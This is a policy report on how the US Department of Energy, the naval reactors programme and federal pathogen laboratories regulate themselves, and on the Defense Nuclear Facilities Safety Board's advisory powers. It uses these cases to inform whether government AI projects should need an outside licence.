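# Self-regulation of government nuclear and biological facilities, and what it implies for licensing government AI

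## Which government nuclear and biological sites operate without an outside licence?

In the United States, a company that wants to run a nuclear power reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that runs no reactors of its own. A licence is the permission a facility needs from a regulator to operate, and the regulator can restrict or withdraw it. The federal government oversees many of its own hazardous nuclear and biological sites differently. The Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the nuclear weapons complex and the national laboratories, sets and enforces the safety rules at most of its own nuclear facilities. A joint programme of the Navy and DOE oversees the Navy's reactors. Federal laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must register, as private ones do, but the two agencies that register and inspect them also run such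 laboratories themselves.

The sites with no outside licence are most DOE nuclear facilities and the naval reactors. The pathogen laboratories hold something close to a licence, but the authority that issues it is not fully external.

A law that licensed the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems would have to either cover or exempt the government's own projects, including systems that private companies supply for classified use. The nuclear and biological sites offer some evidence of what happens when government projects don't need an outside licence.

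### Four arrangements

Independent licensing separates the regulator from the operator. The NRC writes the rules for commercial reactors, inspects the plants and can shut them down, and it has no production target that a shutdown would cause it to miss.

Under self-regulation, the body that runs a facility, or pays a contractor to run it, also sets and enforces its safety rules. An official notice in the Federal Register (1995) used this term, saying that the Department of Energy (DOE) "self-regulates" under the Atomic Energy Act. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), by the DOE official Sosson, quotes the board's statute, which refers to the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of the department's defence nuclear facilities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said in *Nuclear Safety* (2008) that DOE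 was unusual among federal agencies in regulating itself. GAO saw a potential conflict between meeting the department's mission and giving safety enough attention.

Advisory oversight is review by an outside body that can investigate and make recommendations but cannot give orders. The main example is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (the safety board), which Congress created in 1988. In a letter printed in the 2008 GAO report, its members objected to the description "purely advisory" because the Secretary must notify Congress and the public after rejecting a recommendation. Ten years earlier, though, the board had praised Congress for setting it up as an independent advisory agency and not as a regulator (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 1998). "Advisory" is a fair description if it means only that the board cannot close a facility.

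In sister-agency inspection, one federal agency inspects another's facility while running similar facilities itself. This applies to laboratories with select agents, the federally listed pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to possess, use or transfer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) jointly manage the Select Agent Program, which registers and inspects these laboratories. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) pointed out that both agencies have registered laboratories of their own.

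### How the weapons complex stayed outside

From 1946 a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the US government's atomic facilities, with weapons as its first priority. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, which the commission licensed while it continued to promote the technology. But the act required no licence for contractors who built or operated facilities on the commission's behalf. That exemption is still in the U.S. Code, in a section titled *Exclusions from license requirement*. It made little difference at the time, because the commission would have been licensing its own facilities.

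By the early 1970s, critics saw a basic conflict between regulating the nuclear industry and developing new technology for it. According to GAO, a Senate committee report described the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 as a response to that criticism. The act broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, giving licensing to the new NRC and the laboratories and weapons plants to the Energy Research and Development Administration. DOE took over the laboratories and plants after Congress created it in 1977.

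The split addressed the conflict in the private industry but not in the weapons complex. The exclusion for the old commission's contractors survived, and a clause of the 1974 act, now in the U.S. Code, let the new administration keep its functions relating to the safe operation of its own facilities. Under the NRC's current rule, *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a prime contractor of DOE still needs no licence to build or operate a reactor for the department at a site that the government owns or controls, or as part of atomic weapons work. The rule also exempts reactors that the Department of Defense acquires under its own section of the Atomic Energy Act.

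Congress then barred the use of any funds it authorises for any purpose related to NRC licensing of a DOE defence activity or facility, so the agencies could not pay for licensing even if the NRC chairman and the energy secretary both wanted it. The provision, which the U.S. Code titles *Restriction on licensing requirement for certain defense activities and facilities*, dates from 1979 and 1980. Congress re-enacted it in December 2025, and the same wording is now in title 10 of the U.S. Code (2025).

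In the late 1980s, members of Congress grew alarmed at the state of the ageing plants and reconsidered outside control. By then, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's report on its first five years, DOE and its predecessors had run the weapons complex for nearly half a century without independent outside oversight. Congress accepted the Senate Committee on Armed Services' recommendation to leave responsibility for nuclear safety with the Secretary of Energy, for reasons of national security, and to add an advisory board.

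Fear of delay drove this choice. In 1998 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cited warnings from the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the directors of DOE's national laboratories that significant delay in the weapons programme could have serious consequences for national security. These witnesses ran or relied on the programme that a regulator might have slowed, and the board owed its existence to the arrangement it was defending. They may still have been right, since licensing often takes time. But the argument covers only weapons work and doesn't justify leaving DOE's civilian research facilities unlicensed as well.

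Naval reactors have even less outside oversight, with neither an NRC licence nor advice from the safety board, whose statute excludes the naval programme. Executive Order 12344, which President Reagan signed in 1982, made the programme's director responsible for "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" on radiation, covering the environment and the safety and health of workers, operators and the general public (Reagan Library, 1982). Naval Reactors (2025) reports that it has "total responsibility", from research and design to the disposal of old plants. A law of December 2025, in the U.S. Code as *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), keeps the order in force until another law changes it.

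### Who owns and who operates DOE sites

DOE owns its nuclear sites, but contractors run them. In 2008 GAO counted 205 "high-hazard" nuclear facilities at 18 sites. An accident at any of these facilities could have serious consequences for workers or the public. They ranged from a test reactor in Idaho to the waste tanks at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State.

DOE's program offices carry out its missions and oversee the contractors' work. Four of them had nuclear facilities at their sites in 2008: the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which makes and maintains nuclear weapons, and the offices for environmental clean-up, science and nuclear energy. A program office also approves the safety basis, the technical analysis and operating limits that a facility must have before it may operate.

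That approval somewhat resembles a licence. When the NRC reviewed DOE's methods at a waste treatment plant under construction at Hanford, it found them similar to its own licensing in some respects but substantially different in practice. The most important difference for self-regulation is that the officials who approve the safety basis belong to the same office that needs the plant to run.

### Government sites that do need permission

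The government has no general exemption, and a federal agency that uses radioactive material is in most cases regulated like any other user. According to GAO, the NRC regulates nearly all federal nuclear facilities outside DOE, along with commercial, industrial, academic and medical users of nuclear material. In many states, a state agency has taken over part of that work by agreement.

DOE itself needs an NRC licence for a few kinds of facility, which the 1974 act lists in the U.S. Code:

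- demonstration reactors, other than those that already existed when the act took effect, if they supply an electric utility or serve to show that a design is fit for commercial use
- stores for high-level radioactive waste from licensed activities, such as commercial power generation
- facilities for the long-term storage of high-level waste that DOE has generated, unless they form part of research and development
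- plants that make mixed plutonium-uranium fuel for commercial reactors under a DOE contract, which Congress added in 1998

The NRC's authority over DOE roughly covers work related to commercial power or the long-term storage of waste. Congress has also lifted its own spending ban at least once when it wanted a licence, in the case of the mixed-fuel plants.

The safety board covers defence nuclear facilities and certain waste stores, but the statute excludes facilities that do no atomic defence work. A civilian DOE research reactor that is not on the NRC's list can therefore lack both a licence and the board's advice.

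Any laboratory, public or private, must register with CDC or USDA if it possesses, uses or transfers a pathogen on the federal list of select agents. Inspectors visit before the agency issues or renews a certificate of registration, which lasts at most three years. According to GAO, 276 laboratories were registered in December 2016, 238 of them with CDC. The system is newer than nuclear licensing. Congress began it in 1996, after someone unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and at first it covered only transfers. Congress added possession and use in 2002, after the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001. The system covers only agents on the list, which had 66 entries in March 2017, so a public or private laboratory that works only with unlisted pathogens, such as West Nile virus, does not have to register.

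The table compares five facilities, on the assumption that both laboratories hold select agents. The inspection arrangements are as of 2017. The last column shows which body can stop work over the operator's objection.

| Facility | Who sets the safety rules | Who inspects | Who can order a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial reactor | NRC | NRC | NRC |
| DOE plutonium facility | DOE | DOE; the safety board also reviews, without power to order | DOE |
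| Naval reactor | Naval Reactors | Naval Reactors | Naval Reactors |
| CDC laboratory | CDC and USDA | USDA leads; CDC inspectors take part | Select Agent Program (CDC and USDA), by suspending the registration |
| Army laboratory | CDC and USDA | CDC or USDA, depending on the registration | Select Agent Program (CDC and USDA), by suspending the registration |

The table lists one regulator for commercial reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and one for naval reactors, the Naval Reactors program. Naval Reactors also has to help keep the fleet at sea, a responsibility the NRC does not have.

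### The five elements of oversight

Such different arrangements need a common test, and GAO's criteria for an effective overseer provide one. GAO first set them out in testimony on 16 June 1987, during the debate that led to the safety board. That October, an assistant comptroller general told a Senate subcommittee why each criterion was necessary (Peach, 1987, *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities*).

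The first requirement was independence, meaning that the overseer had to be structurally separate from DOE so that the department could not influence its funding, staffing or choice of what to examine. Peach's example was the Fernald plant in Ohio. DOE considered closing it in the 1970s and stopped investing in it, then raised its production goals in the early 1980s. According to DOE's own documents, the plant's managers put production ahead of workers' safety and health.

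The overseer also needed technical expertise, both at the top and among the staff who do detailed analysis. Otherwise it would depend on DOE for the information it was supposed to judge. It had to be able to review facilities whenever necessary, with clear access to buildings and records. It also needed authority to make DOE address its findings. To show why, Peach cited the Roddis panel, outside experts whom DOE had asked to examine its N-reactor in Washington State. The panel raised fundamental safety issues, almost all of which DOE's internal studies had already identified. DOE had no duty to act on these issues or to explain a refusal, though it did shut the reactor down for upgrades some months later. Finally, the public needed access to the overseer's findings, unless they were classified.

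Peach judged that the Senate bill then under discussion met all five. Its board could not order a shutdown, but if DOE set aside an important safety recommendation for lack of money, the facility would have to close unless the President asked Congress for the funds. GAO later noted that the law Congress passed in 1988 included many of the features GAO had recommended, but that it was too soon to tell how effective the board could be.

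GAO has since changed the list. In 2008 it merged the ability to review with the authority to have findings addressed, and added enforcement power, which the 1987 bill had not dealt with. This made the test stricter, because a body that can only demand an answer could pass the older version but not the newer one. For pathogen laboratories in 2017, GAO kept enforcement but replaced public access with the weaker "transparency", which means giving key information, as applicable, to those most affected. From here on, the five elements are independence, ability to review, expertise, enforcement power and public access to information.

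Self-regulation is not fully independent, even when the staff are good. The safety board is separate from DOE but has no enforcement power. The Select Agent Program has that power, but it is part of two agencies whose laboratories it regulates.

An overseer could have all five elements and still miss the fault that causes an accident. GAO drew the elements from its long experience of DOE and from talks with nuclear safety experts, and it applies them by judgement, without a score. DOE complained in 2008 that the auditors had measured its internal safety office against a preconceived opinion of what such an office should do. That is partly true of any checklist, but this one grew out of particular failures. Before using it on pathogen laboratories, GAO also checked with Select Agent Program officials and two professional societies that it suited their field.

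## How does the Department of Energy regulate its own nuclear facilities?

DOE's nuclear safety rules are in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 830 covers nuclear safety management, including the safety basis. Part 835 covers workers' exposure to radiation, and Part 820 sets out how DOE enforces its nuclear safety requirements. DOE proposed the first versions of Parts 820 and 830 in December 1991, according to its *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020), the notice of a later amendment. DOE supplements the rules with directives, which are internal orders that bind contractors once DOE writes them into their contracts. In 2008 GAO counted at least 29 rules and directives on nuclear safety.

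Suppose, for example, that a contractor at a weapons site wants to open a new building for plutonium work.

### Getting permission to start

A nuclear facility is first assigned a hazard category based on how far the harm from an accident could spread. In category 1, an accident could have significant radiological consequences beyond the site boundary. In category 2, the consequences could reach beyond the building but not beyond the site, and in category 3 they would stay in the immediate area. All three categories count as high-hazard. In its 2008 audit, GAO found 205 high-hazard facilities, of which two were in category 1 (including the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho), 152 in category 2, 45 in category 3 and six in none of the three. The program office's staff at the site approve the category, so they are the first people who can withhold approval.

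The contractor then writes a safety analysis. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Documented safety analysis*, the contractor must describe the building and the work, and systematically identify natural and man-made hazards. It must also work out what accidents could happen and propose controls, including operating limits for the building. The contractor can use a method from DOE's list or ask DOE to approve another.

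The program office reviews the analysis and records its decision in a safety evaluation report. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DOE approval of safety basis*, the contractor may not start operating a new high-hazard facility, or a major modification of an old one, until DOE has approved the safety basis in such a report. The official who can refuse approval works for the program office, which at a weapons plant is NNSA. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, told Salem (2026), in *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA’s ‘business as usual’*, that "NNSA is a production organization" and always has been. His remark shows that the approving official's superiors want production from the facility, though not that anyone at NNSA approves weak analyses.

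Headquarters provides a second review. After a 2004 recommendation from the safety board, DOE set up Central Technical Authorities to review safety bases independently of the site offices. NNSA and the Office of Science each got one, and the clean-up and nuclear energy offices shared a third. All three sit inside the program offices, so an official who refuses approval at this level also works for an office responsible for the mission.

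### After the building opens

The NRC found, among other differences from its own system, that DOE let design and construction overlap at the Hanford waste treatment plant, which led to larger changes in the safety basis during construction. GAO reported the NRC's view that controlling such changes therefore mattered more for safety under DOE's system than under the NRC's.

DOE controls later changes through a test for an "unreviewed safety question", meaning an issue that goes beyond what DOE considered when it approved the safety basis. The contractor applies this test first and must seek DOE's approval if it finds such a question.

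If a contractor discovered that the analysis itself might be wrong, the 2011 edition of Part 830 in the Code of Federal Regulations required it to put the facility in a safe condition, notify DOE, carry out the test and submit an evaluation before lifting any restrictions. DOE amended the rule in 2020, but under an appendix in the Code, contractors were still expected to have a process for these questions in August 2026.

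The program office can also let a facility run outside its approved safety basis for a while, to avoid a shutdown. The contractor submits a "justification for continued operation", which may include extra precautions. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, a contractor discovered that a fire door to a room with nuclear material was unsafe. It removed all the material and kept it out until it had installed a new door. That seems a sensible use of the procedure, but the official who decides whether to grant the extra time works for the office that would suffer from a shutdown.

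Facility representatives watch the daily work at the sites for DOE, and enforcement coordinators help handle violations. Both work for the program office, which also approves the safety basis. A representative who thinks the safety basis is inadequate would have to persuade that same office.

The first reviewer from outside the program office is DOE's internal oversight office. In 2008 this was the Office of Health, Safety and Security, which the Secretary had created in October 2006. It inspected sites periodically, looking at a sample of the nuclear facilities at each one. The program office had to write a corrective plan for any deficiency the inspectors formally recorded as a finding, and answer their comments on the plan. If the two offices could not agree, the dispute could go up to the Secretary or the deputy secretary, who are responsible for both safety and production. DOE split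 up the oversight office in 2014, and the Office of Enterprise Assessments now does the appraisals.

Finally, DOE can fine the contractor. Contractors report their own violations in a tracking system, and enforcement staff generally investigate the ones that matter most for safety. The staff can send a warning letter or issue a notice of violation, which may carry a fine. The Secretary can order a contractor to correct a violation. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, enforcement of the safety-basis rules concentrates on whether the contractor follows the safety basis in its work. DOE can therefore fine a contractor for exceeding an approved limit, but the fine does not penalize the program office if it approved a poor limit.

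### The Pantex exemptions

Under Part 820, a facility can also get an exemption from parts of the safety-basis rule. The senior official in charge of the activity makes most decisions about exemptions from nuclear safety requirements.

In 2026 NNSA approved two requests for permanent exemptions from its safety requirements at Pantex, the Texas plant where its contractor assembles, dismantles and refurbishes nuclear weapons. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress in July that the exemptions were from requirements in Subpart B of Part 830, which covers the safety basis. One was for the Zone 4 Material Access Area and the other for the Material Staging Capability project. NNSA's own Cognizant Secretarial Officer for Safety approved both, relying on technical reviews from NNSA's Office of Environment, Safety, and Health.

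The exemptions may be justified, since a general rule can fit a particular building badly and the NRC also grants exemptions from its own rules. But unlike the NRC, NNSA needs the output of the plant it regulates, Pantex. Its exemptions are also permanent, while a justification for continued operation is supposed to expire. Nobody outside NNSA can check its reasoning without the technical reviews, which it withheld even from the safety board.

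### What GAO found in 2008

From April 2007 to September 2008, GAO examined whether DOE's internal oversight office met the five elements of effective oversight. The auditors read DOE's rules and directives and interviewed officials, including staff at Oak Ridge, the neighbouring Y-12 weapons plant and Hanford. They also ran a web survey of DOE's sites to count the high-hazard facilities and find out whether each had an up-to-date safety basis.

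The survey was necessary because the oversight office didn't have accurate figures. Its database listed more facilities than the sites reported. The office had decided not to spend resources checking the entries and relied on the program offices to keep them current.

As of December 2007, 31 of the 205 facilities had no approved safety basis that met the 2001 requirements, and the oversight office did not know this. Contractors were supposed to submit their documents by 10 April 2003. At 21 of the 31, the contractor had not updated old documents, and at the other ten it was still preparing the first documents. Under Part 830, a facility with an older approved safety basis keeps working under it until DOE approves the update, but that provision doesn't cover a facility that has never had an approved safety basis.

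About half of the 31 were at Idaho National Laboratory. The program office there had approved their safety bases in 2001. A new program office took over in 2004 and a new contractor in 2005, and they found that the analyses behind those approvals were inadequate. They did not expect to finish the upgrades until 2012. This is some evidence for self-regulation, since DOE found the problem itself. But DOE had also approved the original analyses, and it found the problem only after the management changed.

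A building that lacked an update was not necessarily dangerous. An official at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, which had seven of the 31, saw no obvious risks there, although several of the seven held old containers of uncharacterised waste that might explode or catch fire. The Chemistry and Metallurgy Research Facility at Los Alamos, which was operating under a safety basis from 1998, was more worrying. DOE said that the building had been under almost continuous safety review, but the safety board warned in October 2007 that operating it in its current condition posed significant risks to workers and the public.

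Temporary permissions also lasted a long time. Sixty-seven of the 205 facilities had at least one justification for continued operation. These justifications were 340 days old on average, and their average expected duration was 930 days. One had been in force since March 2003, and DOE officials gave no end date for 27 others. DOE's guidance called for the parties to set a limited life in advance. The oversight office did not routinely take part in these decisions and reviewed them only during periodic inspections.

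These inspections were sometimes far apart. Over one five-year period, the office and its predecessor did not inspect eight of the 22 sites that had high-hazard facilities. They had inspected the seven sites with the most facilities about every three years since 2000, while sites with two to seven facilities went six years on average between inspections. GAO had suggested in 1987 that an overseer without a daily presence at the sites should review them every year.

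The oversight office once had people at the sites, but DOE abolished these posts in 1999 because it considered them redundant and less effective than the program offices' own staff. When DOE formed the new office in 2006, it moved many of its nuclear safety reviewers to the program offices. The new office had no experts in such posts, while its predecessor had more than 20. Two of the five specialist posts in the new office's enforcement branch were also vacant.

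DOE made these decisions because it wanted the people closest to the work, who often know it best, to take responsibility for safety instead of leaving it to an inspector from headquarters. But a stronger program office still has the same conflict of interest. GAO argued that without outside regulation, the internal oversight office needed a larger role because it was the only office free of that conflict.

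The record on fines was mixed. The office used its powers often at the sites with the most high-hazard facilities, and fines may have prevented violations that GAO could not count. But nine of the 25 violations cited most often in DOE's records were at least as frequent in 2007 as in 2005, even though the office had made recurring violations a priority. Better reporting could partly explain any increase, since contractors report their own violations.

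### DOE's reply and what changed

DOE called GAO's draft audit fundamentally flawed, though it generally agreed with three of the five recommendations. It rejected the other two as expensive, redundant and counterproductive. One would have had the oversight office review and agree to the safety basis of new facilities and major modifications. The other would have kept some of the office's staff at the sites. GAO revised both to give DOE more flexibility, suggesting for instance that more frequent inspections could replace a permanent presence.

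DOE had accepted all five recommendations by November 2009, according to *Statement of Mr. Glenn Podonsky* (Podonsky, 2009). Podonsky, who headed the oversight office, also told the safety board that a DOE working group had considered outside regulation that year and that the department would improve its own system instead.

GAO has since closed all five recommendations as implemented. The clearest improvement was in public access. The oversight office put its current appraisal reports on its website and changed its procedures so that new ones would be posted there too, except in rare cases where a report contained sensitive information. It also rebuilt its database to track safety bases and temporary permissions, and revised the guide on their use.

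The changes were weaker on the two recommendations that DOE had resisted. The office gave new and heavily modified facilities priority in its inspection schedule and set up a process for reviewing reports on whether facilities were ready to start. Instead of placing staff at the sites, it added targeted inspections and a committee to share information. These measures improved the information the office received, but in describing them GAO does not mention any right for the office to block a safety basis or any permanent site staff.

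### Project Velocity

On 13 August 2026 DOE announced a large revision of the directives. DOE and its laboratories previously called the effort Project Velocity, and it is now the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative. DOE's announcement does not give the number of directives affected. Two members of Congress counted 46 revised directives and four cancelled ones in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) posted in November. According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), the first phase covered about 58 directives, 34 of which were in that laboratory's contract.

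Project Velocity dates from a memo of 17 October 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). The article describes its aim as rewriting safety, construction and oversight rules so that NNSA can modernise the weapons complex faster. By May 2026, DOE had roughly 80 orders under review, according to a deputy director at Los Alamos.

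The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) gives a broader reason for the changes, which is to remove outdated and duplicative requirements so that scientists, engineers and technicians have more time for their main work. DOE promises to maintain rigorous safety and security standards. It also notes that Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others have criticised the complexity of the directives for more than three decades.

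This argument is reasonable, since a long list of overlapping requirements can make work less safe by making the important ones easy to miss. But it supports simplification in general, and the safety of these changes depends on which requirements DOE removed. An earlier reform also eliminated or combined requirements that DOE thought unclear or duplicative. GAO reviewed that reform and found its benefits unclear and some safety concerns unresolved, according to Safety+Health's *Better analysis of DOE safety reforms needed, GAO says*. DOE disputed the findings but agreed to analyse costs and benefits.

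The two members of Congress want to know whether DOE did such an analysis this time. On 20 November 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that handle DOE's budget, asked the department's acting inspector general to evaluate the project. They were concerned that the changes weaken safety protections and end both the standardised reporting of incidents and injuries and the formal procedures for settling disputes. Their letter asks four sets of questions:

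- whom DOE consulted, and whether contractors proposed or drafted any of the new wording
- what safety assessments or risk analyses justified the changes, and whether saving money was the main purpose
- whether the changes reduce DOE's ability to oversee its contractors
- whether DOE will still detect cost overruns, delays, workers' exposures and operational risks early

They asked for a briefing within 30 days, by 20 December, on the scope and timing of the review. The inspector general can investigate and publish findings but can't restore a directive.

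DOE says it worked with laboratory leaders, and Berkeley Lab also mentions their input. Good regulators consult the people they regulate, who know which requirements waste time. It is still fair to question the contractors' role here, because they and the department both gain from faster work and no outside regulator had to agree to the result. The safety board would normally have commented on drafts, but it did not get to see many of them.

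### Changes to the rules themselves

Regulations are harder to change than directives, because DOE normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. For example, on 29 May 2026 DOE issued a rule that would have put expiry dates on many of its regulations, to take effect on 13 July unless it received adverse comments. It received some and withdrew the rule on 9 July, as Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports. A parallel proposal with the same goal is still open.

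That rule never included Parts 820, 830 or 835. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) explains that these parts underlie the federal system of financial protection for nuclear accidents, and that possible expiry dates might have a chilling effect on the market. Because its contractors need this protection, DOE has a reason to keep its basic nuclear safety rules even while it looks for others to remove.

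DOE is also trying to relax requirements for particular kinds of work. In January 2026 it proposed changes to Part 851, its rule on workers' safety and health (Department of Energy, *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing*, 2026). According to AIHA (2026), an association of occupational health specialists, the proposal would remove several requirements and add a section for contractors of the Office of Nuclear Energy. In the weapons programme, NNSA's acting administrator signed a charter in August 2025 for a team to speed up production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board noted that the charter's topics included reducing safety-basis requirements.

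The most disputed change concerns radiation. Part 835 limits a worker's annual dose, generally to 5 rem, and requires contractors to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below that limit. The ALARA requirement rests on the cautious assumption that any dose, however small, carries some risk.

On 9 January 2026, an internal DOE memo announced the end of the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle in the department's practices and regulations. The news service E&E News obtained the memo three days later. According to *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* (Campbell, Jochim and Noble, 2026), the memo relied on a report from DOE's Idaho National Laboratory. The report found no consistent evidence of statistically significant harm from doses below 10 rem at low dose rates, and it recommended keeping the 5 rem limit and dropping ALARA below it. Some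 health experts said the report misstated the evidence.

It is not entirely clear how far DOE has carried this out. Campbell and colleagues cite a later E&E News report, from 21 January, that ALARA was still the department's standard. The law firm Pillsbury writes that DOE eliminated it in January without a direct replacement. McDermott (2026) reported in a July Associated Press article, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, that DOE had already stopped using it. DOE most likely made the decision in January and changed its practice over the following months. Rewriting Part 835 takes longer. The dose limits have not changed, and at the end of June the safety board was still waiting to see draft revisions.

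The NRC is moving in the same direction. In 2021 it rejected a petition to abandon ALARA and the assumption behind it, after 535 of 635 public comments opposed the idea. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reconsider, and by July 2026 it was proposing to replace ALARA with measures that become stricter as doses approach the limit. An outside regulator is evidently subject to political pressure too. But the NRC published its proposal, including the replacement for ALARA, before changing the rule, while DOE's decision became public because somebody leaked a memo.

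## What powers does the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board have?

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) can inspect DOE's defence nuclear facilities, demand information about them and make recommendations that the Secretary of Energy must answer in public. It cannot write binding rules, fine anyone or close a building. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), it is the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at these facilities, which number about 100 across ten active sites.

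### Why Congress wanted an adviser

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Congress began to examine the safety of DOE's reactors more closely. By May 1987 even DOE accepted that it needed a permanent outside body to review its safety, so the debate was mostly about what powers that body should have.

*Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009), a history that the Library of Congress prepared for the board, describes several rival bills. One would have put the weapons complex under the NRC. Another, from Representative Norman Dicks, would have created an agency whose head could suspend operations at a plant that did not reasonably protect the public. Senator John Glenn proposed a board that could only make recommendations, but his critics thought the Secretary of Energy would need the President's agreement to reject some of them.

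The NRC did not want the job, citing a lack of resources, the technical differences between DOE's production reactors and commercial ones, and its inexperience with weapons work. It also wanted to keep civilian and military uses of atomic energy clearly separate.

People had a concrete reason to fear that a strong overseer would delay weapons work. The reactors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina were then the country's only source of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the yield of nuclear weapons. Weapons need fresh tritium because it has a half-life of about 12 years. In late 1987 the reactors were not running at full power, and some argued that the United States would be "unilaterally disarming" if it could not replace the tritium. The complex was also so run-down that a strict overseer could always have found something to fix, and DOE wanted to decide for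 itself whether to repair an old plant or save the money for a new one.

These concerns were serious, but the same reactors were also a good argument for stronger oversight. Between 1979 and 1986, four of them ran at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could have handled in an accident.

Advice without enforcement power also had a poor record. In the late 1950s, an advisory committee said containment domes were essential for the N-reactor in Washington State, and the government ignored it. A 1966 report recommending major safety reforms did not become public for 21 years. DOE's under secretary, Joseph Salgado, replied that the new board would be different because it would work in public and the Secretary would have to respond to it by a fixed date. Glenn doubted that publicity would be enough, since much of what the board and DOE would need to discuss was classified.

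Congress mostly sided with DOE. It had the President decide only on imminent or severe threats, and told the board to consider whether its advice was technically and economically feasible. President Reagan signed the law on 29 September 1988, and the board began work in October 1989. DOE had reason to accept the compromise because it hoped to rebuild its production capacity and needed more public trust to get the money.

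### What the board can see and demand

DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) gives the board five members, whom the President appoints for five-year terms with the Senate's consent. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. None may work for DOE or its contractors or have a significant financial relationship with them. The board needs three members for a quorum but had only two in August 2025.

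The Board's jurisdiction covers DOE reactors and plants that make or use nuclear material for national security. It also covers DOE's nuclear waste storage facilities, except those that the NRC licenses under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act. The law excludes naval reactors, facilities that do no atomic defence work, the transport of nuclear explosives and nuclear material, and any facility that belongs to the United States Enrichment Corporation.

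The safety of the weapons themselves is also outside the board's functions, but the board is allowed to see any weapons information it needs for its other work. DNFSB (2026) interprets this to mean that it oversees safety when workers assemble or dismantle weapons at Pantex, but not the design of the weapons. The two can be hard to separate. For example, electrical testers at Pantex check some of a weapon's safety components, but a stray current from a tester could also create a serious hazard for the plant.

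The Secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the board considers necessary. Until December 2019 the law required only "ready access", according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023). Congress also clarified then that access does not depend on the hazard category DOE gives a building. The Secretary may refuse access only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. If the Secretary refuses a written request, both the board and the Secretary must tell Congress in reports due by 1 January and 1 July each year. Contractors must cooperate only as far as their contracts provide or they consent.

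The board must investigate any event or practice at a defence nuclear facility that it finds has harmed, or may harm, public health and safety. It can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which it can ask a federal court to enforce. It must review the design of a new facility before construction begins, but nothing it does or fails to do may delay construction.

Finally, the board can set reporting requirements that bind the Secretary. This is the closest it comes to giving an order, but the Secretary only has to tell the board what DOE is doing about a problem, not fix it. In fiscal year 2024 the board sent 20 letters with technical reports on safety issues, ten of which contained a reporting requirement, according to GAO. One of the ten concerned a plutonium plant at Savannah River, whose design was based on the assumption that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and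 get out before they received any dose. The board asked for a written report and a briefing because DOE's other plutonium plants were not designed on that assumption.

### How a recommendation works

The board's main tool is a formal recommendation. Since 2013 the board has had to send the Secretary a draft first, with its findings and supporting data. The table gives the time limits in the U.S. Code.

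| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Send a draft | Board | At least 30 days before the final version |
| Comment on the draft (optional) | Secretary | 30 days, unless the board allows more |
| Publish the final recommendation | Board | "Promptly" after the Secretary receives it; the public then has 30 days to comment |
| Accept or reject it, in whole or in part | Secretary | 45 days from publication; the board may allow up to 45 more |
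| Comment on the Secretary's response | Public | 30 days from its publication |
| Reaffirm or revise the recommendation after a rejection | Board | None |
| Make a final decision after a rejection | Secretary | 30 days from receiving the board's notice |
| Send the board a plan for carrying out what the Secretary accepted | Secretary | 90 days from publication of the final decision; 45 more if the Secretary explains the delay to the board and Congress |
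| Complete the plan | Secretary | One year from sending it; if it takes longer, the Secretary must explain the delay to Congress |

After a final decision on a rejected recommendation, the Secretary must publish the reasons and send them to six committees of Congress. If the Secretary finds that a recommendation is impracticable for lack of money, or that it would prevent DOE from meeting the annual requirements for the weapons stockpile, the Secretary must report to the President and the same committees.

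If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it skips the draft and sends its recommendation to the President and the Secretary of Energy at the same time, with a copy for the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy advises the President, who decides whether to accept the recommendation. Once the President has received it, the board must promptly publish it and send it to the committees. The President must promptly tell the committees the decision and the reasons for it. The law sets no number of days for any of these steps, so even in an emergency the board cannot force a decision by a particular date.

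Classified information stays out of the published documents under both procedures.

### How a duty to answer can force action

DOE could ignore its earlier advisers without anyone outside noticing. Under the 1988 law, the Secretary must respond to the board's recommendations by a public deadline. If the Secretary rejects a recommendation, DOE must publish the reasons, which the board can challenge and which go to the committees that control DOE's budget. Accepting one requires a plan with commitments that Congress and the public can check. This scrutiny may lead officials to fix problems because defending inaction would be harder.

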